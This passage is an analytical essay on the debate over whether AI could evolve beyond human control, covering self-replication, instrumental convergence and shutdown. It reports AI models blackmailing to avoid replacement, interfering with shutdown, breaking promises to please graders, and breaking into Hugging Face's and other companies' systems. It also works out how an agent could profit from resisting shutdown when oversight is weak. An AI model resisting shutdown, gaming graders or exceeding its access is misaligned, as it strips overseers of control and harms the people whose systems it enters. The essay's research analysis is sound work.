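Boudry condensed his essay into a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, which PNAS published in July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thought the three scientists had overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. A thousand trials will almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in a million uses. Boudry replied that dog breeders also worked from outward traits. But a company may run copies of the same model millions of times a day, so a rare fault in a model can affect far more people than a rare fault in one dog.

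In April, according to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues wrote that known agents could not fully replicate themselves. In July they presented their most important new evidence, a 2025 paper in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and a 2026 paper in which systems copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in host machines. They acknowledged that evolution had not produced this ability, but said it made an ecosystem scenario possible. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds to their other points but not to this one, although his position depends on people controlling which systems get copied. The experiments don't show that blind selection has begun, which would require copies to survive outside human control, differ in heritable ways and keep reproducing.

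Rana and Singh's (2026) letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, lists five properties for judging how close a system is to evolving without human control: whether it can create new instances by itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist from one instance to the next, whether it can change them, whether anything selects among the variants, and what access it has to the outside world. The Darwin Gödel Machine seems to have the first four, but it runs in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Rana and Singh would require developers to record each system's ancestry and would forbid agents to acquire cloud computing on their own. Their test is more useful than the choice between breeder and ecosystem, because a system can acquire these properties one at a time.

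The two sides also argued about precaution. Müller and colleagues quote the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, policy should address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

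Boudry objects that the precautionary principle counts the dangers of a new technology but not the harm of doing without it. He blames it for tens of thousands of deaths from fossil-fuel pollution that nuclear energy would have prevented, and for blindness and stunted growth among children who could have eaten Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop that supplies vitamin A. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, which Boudry says the disease caused far more often than the vaccine did.

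Boudry concedes that AI might be an exception to the case against the precautionary principle. Even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a persistent critic of that principle, accepts an "anti-catastrophe principle" for risks that are very bad and irreversible. Boudry grants that if the most worried experts are right, no benefit would justify the gamble. But he doubts their expertise because he finds many AI researchers naive about psychology and biology. That objection is odd in a reply to Müller and Szathmáry, who are both evolutionary biologists.

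The Rio Declaration is weaker than the rule Müller and colleagues draw from it, because it covers only cost-effective measures. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would probably qualify, since few people have a legitimate use for such agents. But the three scientists also call for centralised human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institution. That would sacrifice much more, since it is hard to see how anyone could publish model weights under such a rule. Boudry is right that governments would have to weigh the lost benefits of a measure like that.

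A smaller dispute concerned COVID-19. The three had asked in their April paper whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that wild selection had shaped the virus's ancestors over hundreds of millions of years, whereas humans have always controlled AI. The three replied that they had meant instead that scientists already knew every conceivable route to such a disease and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts this, since many epidemiologists had expected influenza to cause the next pandemic. He thinks it will be equally hard to predict which feral AIs would cause trouble. If he is right, that is a reason to restrict self-replication in general rather than wait to identify the dangerous kinds.

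The two sides are closer on policy than this exchange suggests. Both think blind selection of AI in the wild would be dangerous, and that breeding is fundamentally different from it. Boudry endorses the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. They disagree about how near the danger is and how bad it would be.

### Viruses and parasites

Boudry expects some AIs to go feral eventually, but he uses two comparisons to argue that civilisation would survive. One is with computer viruses, which he calls a natural experiment that has been running since the 1980s, with billions of machines to attack. Defenders have never eliminated them, but viruses have not taken over the internet either. A reader of his essay added that every processor has an owner, so a feral AI would have to steal large amounts of computing power without anyone noticing.

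The experiment is less informative than it looks because, as Godfrey-Smith pointed out, most computer viruses spread but do not mutate. Some disguise their code with each copy, but people usually write the improved versions, so defenders have mainly competed with human programmers working at human speed. An AI that could rewrite its own methods would not depend on those programmers for improvements. Boudry expects defenders to have docile AIs of their own, which is plausible as long as those are about as capable as the feral ones.

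Boudry also compares feral AIs to parasites, which rarely wipe out their hosts. A parasite that kills its host too quickly can no longer spread, but this restrains only a parasite that needs its host. A feral AI that depended on people to run power stations and make chips would have a similar reason to keep them alive. One that didn't need them would be more like a competitor. Müller and his co-authors mention cyanobacteria, which filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier life, and which didn't depend on the organisms they displaced. Boudry himself notes that early humans drove several large animals to extinction, though he adds that feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated ones.

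Research on engineered organisms gives some support to each side. According to *From domination to partnership*, the few large field releases of engineered bacteria ended with the bacteria declining or being absorbed into local populations, without ecological disruption. This fits Boudry's view that an escape need not end in catastrophe. But *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that went feral, shows that many domesticated species establish themselves outside human control. *Microbial Primer* discusses a more worrying case, bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. Nobody has made such bacteria, but immune systems would probably fail to recognise them, and they could be devastating even without toxins. Feral AIs might similarly meet institutions that had never faced anything like them, whereas Boudry's parasites evolved alongside hosts that could fight back.

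### Catastrophe without blind selection

Hendrycks worries less about a single AI that suddenly wipes people out than about competition among many AIs that leaves humans a "second-class species". Such arguments are called multipolar because the harm comes from competition among many actors, even if none of them intends it. Some multipolar arguments do not require the machines to be selfish.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made such an argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They hold that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can do these jobs better and more cheaply, each company or government has a good reason to switch. As they do, institutions have less need to respond to what people want. The changes also reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers can press for policies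 that weaken those workers further. People could permanently lose control without any AI seizing it.

The AIs in this story could all be domesticated by Boudry's criterion, because people decide at each step which systems to adopt. His reply to Hendrycks therefore doesn't answer it. Detection would not help much either, because nobody removes a system for doing its job well, so d in the example would be close to zero. Boudry comes closest to an answer in a reply to a reader who suggested that selection might act on a person and an AI together. He said that people have always had tools, and that societies have been selecting against fraudsters and predators for thousands of years. But people ran those defences, and the defences worked partly because rulers and employers needed the people they protected, a need that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear.

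The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use a simple model to ask whether many powerful AIs would be safer than one. Suppose each AI has a probability p of sharing human aims. With one AI, humanity survives with probability p. With many, a share p of them are on humanity's side, and if they all bargain peacefully, people can expect to keep about that share of the resources. A cautious person would prefer many AIs. But the AIs might fight instead, or it might be easy for the hostile ones to destroy humanity. Safe systems might also be less capable than unsafe ones. This "alignment tax" would make s positive for unsafe systems even if people did all the copying.

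In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc rejects four of their reasons for doubting that AIs will share human aims, including an argument from selection pressures. He wants a concrete mechanism that leads from conflict to destruction, since states with conflicting goals usually do not destroy each other. *Gradual Disempowerment* offers a mechanism, and permanent loss of human autonomy counts as destruction under the definition Svarc adopts. The paper does not show how fast the process would run, or that voters would fail to stop it. The precautionary principle might not help voters stop it. Cappelen and colleagues report the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's point that when a risk accumulates through many small developments, no single one looks dangerous enough to prohibit.

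### What competing laboratories did in 2026

Boudry's position also depends on whether companies under pressure select against harmful traits. He cites Will Rinehart, who argues that AI companies are racing towards better alignment because competition to release models has given them strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Rinehart's evidence is that newer models score better on alignment tests. Boudry sees this as domestication working as it should. The higher scores do suggest that companies remove the faults they can measure. But scores would also rise if models became better at recognising tests, so they are weak evidence about faults that the tests miss.

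OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The pause shows that a leading company can stop despite competition. But it lasted eleven days and followed a containment failure, and OpenAI gave up much less than it would have by abandoning a profitable model.

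In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to *AISN #81* (September 2026), a newsletter from Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left and called OpenAI's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Both men had inside knowledge, but two resignations cannot show how often a company finds a harmful trait and releases the model anyway.

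That frequency matters as much as the quality of the tests. In the example, d is the chance of detecting a carrier multiplied by the chance that the company then removes it. Rinehart's evidence is about better tools, while the resignations are about companies' willingness to act on the results. A company that detected half of all carriers but removed only a tenth of those would have a d of 5 per cent, and the trait would spread.

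## Whether an AI could resist shutdown without having evolved to

An AI might resist shutdown for a reason unrelated to selection, even if people controlled every step of its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich set this possibility aside in 2024. Boudry took it up in March 2026, in his essay on HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills crew members after learning that they plan to disconnect it.

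### Instrumental convergence and Turner's theorem

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that an agent is usually more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it continues to exist, keeps the same goal, becomes more capable and controls more resources. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, illustrated the point about survival with a robot sent for coffee: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The robot could resist shutdown without fearing death or disliking people, as long as it foresaw that nobody would get coffee if it were switched off and had some means of preventing that. Giving it a harmless goal therefore wouldn't rule out resistance. A robot that wanted to be as certain as possible of delivering the coffee would even have a reason to disable people who might interfere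 later.

Alex Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in 2021 using Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. Suppose one action switches the agent off permanently, while staying on lets it reach any of nine other states and remain there. An agent that cares only about the long run should go to whichever of the ten states has the highest reward. If we assign ten different rewards to the states in every possible way, the "off" state gets the highest reward in a tenth of the arrangements, and in the rest the best policy is to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues extended this counting argument to any environment with a suitable symmetry, showing that for most reward functions the optimal policy keeps options open.

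The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally and that staying on leaves it more options. According to a commenter on the Human Progress newsletter, Turner later relaxed the optimality assumption. But the theorem counts possible reward functions, and it doesn't predict which ones developers will choose or what a trained network will pursue. If a designer gives the "off" state the highest reward, the agent will switch itself off.

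The philosopher Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that power would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will actually pursue power. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* adopts this distinction. Turner's theorem supports the first claim, but Boudry mainly disputes the second.

### Two senses of "goal"

Boudry calls the argument "too clever by half" and attributes its appeal to projection. Until recently, every goal-directed agent people knew had evolved by natural selection. Such agents have a drive to survive, and people also resist anyone who tries to override their aims. In the HAL essay for Human Progress, Boudry argues that these traits come from evolution, so we shouldn't expect them in a machine that hasn't undergone blind selection. He sees the same projection in Russell's "gorilla problem", which compares people facing a superintelligence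 with gorillas, whose fate now depends on humans.

In July 2026 Boudry blamed the word "goal" for much of the confusion. He argued that evolved creatures have "non-negotiable, context-invariant drives", tied to a sense of self and an urge to preserve it, while digital systems have narrow targets that apply only in a particular context. A chess program "wants" to win, for example, but no chess program resists being unplugged just before checkmate.

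The chess program doesn't test Russell's argument, because it represents the board but not its own power switch, and it can only make legal moves. In Turner's terms, shutdown isn't among its states. An agent that can read its operators' messages and run commands on their computers could find out about a planned shutdown and try to prevent it.

Boudry offered a better example in the newsletter's comments: a drone ordered to find a target and blow itself up. It clearly has no survival instinct. A commenter answered that the drone still has to survive until it reaches the target. Boudry replied that it merely follows a strategy and wouldn't care if someone overruled the order. But instrumental convergence predicts exactly this kind of survival, pursued as a means and only for as long as it is useful. Whether the drone would accept a recall depends on how its makers built it.

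Boudry thinks designers can build an AI to accept shutdown. He says its goals should always be conditional, such as "Do X or optimize for Y only while you are running", and designers could add a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the reward to zero. He also rejects Isaac Asimov's Third Law of Robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence.

The engineer Eric Drexler reached similar conclusions independently, and Boudry now cites him. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler describes a collection of AI services as the alternative to a single rational agent. His essay *The Resource Frame* (AI Prospects, revised January 2026) adds that developers increasingly build "compound" systems. One application may call dozens of specialised models for brief tasks, leaving no persistent entity that could have an interest in its own survival. Training rewards performance on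 tasks, and a system's own persistence is not part of the objective.

Drexler draws his conclusions more carefully than Boudry. He calls arguments for instrumental convergence "correct given their conditions", the main condition being that the system pursues a final goal. He accepts that reinforcement learning, imitation of people or a design that maintains goals over time could produce such a system. He also says that pessimists have the heavier burden of proof, because they have to show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he only has to show that some safe design exists. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks catastrophe is inevitable, but it doesn't answer Hendrycks, who expects companies to choose the more autonomous design if it makes more money.

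### The difficulty of making an agent indifferent

Boudry's proposed rules are harder to apply than they look. Suppose an agent earns 10 points if it finishes a task and keeps 4 if someone stops it halfway. Telling it to collect points only while it is running doesn't make it indifferent to being stopped, since it collects more by running longer. Penalizing resistance works only if operators notice it. If they notice with probability q and an agent caught resisting scores zero, resisting earns 10(1 − q) points on average and complying earns 4, so resisting earns more whenever q is below 0.6. Designers would also have to define resistance. Disabling a switch obviously counts, but an agent might instead word its reports so that nobody thinks of stopping it.

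Designers could instead give the agent 6 points whenever someone stops it, so that both outcomes are worth 10. If they gave it 7 by mistake, the agent would prefer to be stopped and might provoke its operators into doing it. Nate Soares and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that even at exactly 6, an indifferent agent has no reason to keep its off switch working.

These calculations assume that the agent wants what its designers wrote down. But developers of language models mostly reward behaviour, and they get whatever internal tendencies produced it. In one experiment, an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead, because the coin had always been on the right. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes this problem seriously in his report on power-seeking AI, which a commenter also raised with Boudry. He assigns a substantial probability to dangerous power-seeking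 even if designers intend their systems to accept correction, and his argument doesn't rely on self-replication.

On Substack, Boudry wrote that an authorised controller should always be able to overrule an AI's goals, and added, "I don't see why that would be impossible." It probably is possible. But the running agent's goal was neither evolved nor programmed, and neither of Boudry's two senses of "goal" covers it.

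### Blackmail and shutdown experiments

In a simulation that Anthropic published in 2025, its model Claude managed email for a fictional company. Claude learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Reagle's *Claude is HAL* describes a harsher scenario in which the executive is trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the AI can cancel the alert that would bring help.

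Boudry thinks the blackmail was role-play. Language models continue stories, and the story in this simulation contained a secret, a deadline and colleagues who mourned the AI as if it were a friend facing execution. He quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says that a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will produce text to match, just as it would write romance in a romance novel. This plausibly explains why the model chose blackmail in particular. Boudry adds that the model only produced text, which is true of the simulation, but an agent with a working email account would do more than that. He accepts this, and warns against giving today's agents unrestricted access to people's email and bank accounts.

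A commenter on the Human Progress newsletter challenged Boudry with a less dramatic study by Palisade Research, which ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, in up to 97 per cent of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to. Boudry replied that the same models comply when the wording or framing changes, so they have no stable drive to survive. The commenter agreed that they have no such drive, but pointed out that Boudry had called today's models "completely indifferent" to shutdown, and that even occasional resistance makes this false.

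Boudry conceded the point, then asked whether anyone believed that the model really cared. ChatGPT can write love letters, he said, without being in love. The commenter answered that if a model can be said to care about completing a task, it can also be said to care about avoiding shutdown when it avoids shutdown to complete the task. One could instead say that models care about nothing, but then they don't care about answering questions correctly either.

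The commenter has the stronger argument, because instrumental convergence doesn't require an AI to have a stable desire to live. It predicts that an AI will resist shutdown when that would interrupt a task, but not when it has nothing left to do. Boudry's reading better explains why small changes in wording affect whether an AI resists, since a careful planner's reasons for staying on shouldn't depend on phrasing.

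A contributor to the discussion of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* accepts that language models lack coherent preferences over time unless a prompt or surrounding software gives them some. The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, told Krier that people at AI companies talk about models' motivations because it is "useful and predictive". Boudry objects that this assumes each system has a coherent cluster of drives. For someone deciding whether to deploy an agent, though, a reliable prediction of when it will resist shutdown is more useful than knowing whether it cares about being shut down.

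### Goals that nobody asked for

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that learn to please their graders, further challenges Boudry's position. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts at tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to please the grader looks the same as one that tries to do what the developers intend. The study presents a way to tell the two apart.

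The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They used training instead of prompts because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in a prompt as a test. Finally, they gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise.

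| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. The results changed comparatively little over the run when the documents set two other parties, such as users and developers, against each other. This suggests the models had become more responsive to graders in particular, not just more suggestible. Training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

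Boudry's claim that AI systems want nothing "beyond what has been programmed into them" fits these results badly, since nobody programmed o3 to break promises for a grader's approval. Role-play learned from human writing doesn't explain the trend well either, because the models had already learned from that writing before reinforcement learning began.

But seeking reward is different from seeking survival. A model that only wanted high scores would shut down willingly if it believed the grader rewarded that. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might also please graders to avoid modification or gain influence later, and their test can't distinguish the two motives. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it.

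Some researchers have begun to explain how such tendencies spread by using the Price equation, which Hendrycks used for evolution. They treat a model's possible responses as the individuals in a population. Responses that score well become more probable, as if they had left more copies. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was trained on school mathematics problems and rewarded only for correct answers, while features of its internal activity were tracked. Training changed only the layers after the one being measured, which eliminated the equation's term for biased copying. The remaining term, the covariance between a feature and success, accurately accounted for how the features changed over 20 training steps. A trait can therefore spread without anyone rewarding it, if it tends to accompany something that is rewarded.

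Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several laboratories, proposes a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In an invented example, if a model practises 1,000 times in one environment, a trick that works only there gets as much reinforcement as a general strategy. If it practises 10 times in each of 100 environments, each local trick gets at most 10 rounds of reinforcement, while the general strategy can still get 1,000. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

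If the hypothesis is right, it is a problem for Boudry, because he treats goals that hold across contexts as a mark of evolved creatures. A similarly general strategy could arise without anyone asking for it, even while people kept complete control of the training. He could fairly reply that this is still domestication, since people choose the graders and the environments. But developers have good commercial reasons to make training more varied, and on this account they would accidentally be selecting for a general strategy. Drexler is right that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play more often, but the system might still learn to care about the score.

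### The 2026 break-ins

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous agent had entered part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the agent was its own. According to Elcomsoft, OpenAI had switched off the model's refusals on cybersecurity for an internal test, and the agent had searched for the test's answers. OpenAI published two technical reports on the incident in late August. In *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) discusses them as a warning to other companies.

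According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), investigators from Redwood Research and METR, two organisations that study AI risk, estimated that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Parts of their account are uncertain because they used another AI model to analyse the transcripts. That model repeatedly left out evidence and was overconfident, and the METR researchers said they could not rule out that it had lied, Platformer reported. Ajeya Cotra nevertheless said the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

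Boudry discussed the attack in reply to a reader who expected agents with coherent, long-term goals to arrive soon. He said there was no evidence that the agent had resisted shutdown or reprogramming, and that the matter ended when Hugging Face's security team intervened. He has a point about survival. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described some agents as sacrificing themselves while ensuring that the group could recover from being wiped out. In a column on the VUB website, the Brussels professor Ann Dooms criticised this account as anthropomorphic. But if Patel has the facts roughly right, the agents protected a shared project at the expense of individual agents. That would be evidence against an instinct for self-preservation, though it wouldn't make the project any easier to stop.

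Instrumental convergence predicts that an AI will seek resources as well as survival as means to its goals, and these agents broke into a real company merely to do well on a test. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls this a textbook case of an AI pursuing task success in unintended ways, and argues that training for such success gives models goals, including the goal of gaining useful capabilities. Boudry answers that the agents' objectives were still short-sighted and tied to the assigned task. Even if so, an objective tied to one task was enough to cause the break-in. The number of agents also poses a problem for the argument from compound systems, since hundreds of them could pursue a common end without forming a single, persistent entity.

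Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

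Boudry's role-play reading fits these cases better than it fits the Hugging Face attack, because the models were acting within a story their testers had given them. But the reading offers only limited reassurance, because the models carried on despite signs that the story was false, and they entered real companies' systems.

Boudry has moved some way towards this view. In his replies on Substack, he says that self-preservation imitated from human writing is a real danger and could be "behaviorally indistinguishable" from the genuine kind. He would support "hard limits on long-horizon autonomous agents without proper guardrails", whatever we call their agency. He also told a commenter that an AI able to take over the world against human resistance would have genuine goals, though he denies that greater intelligence or longer planning would automatically produce such a system.

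He doesn't specify the limits. Drexler's essay suggests one way to set them, in which some AI systems draft plans, people choose among the plans, and other systems carry out the chosen tasks with limited authority and resources. An agent limited this way could be highly capable without being able to prevent its own shutdown. The limits would have to cover groups of agents as well as single ones and hold during testing, when both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real systems.
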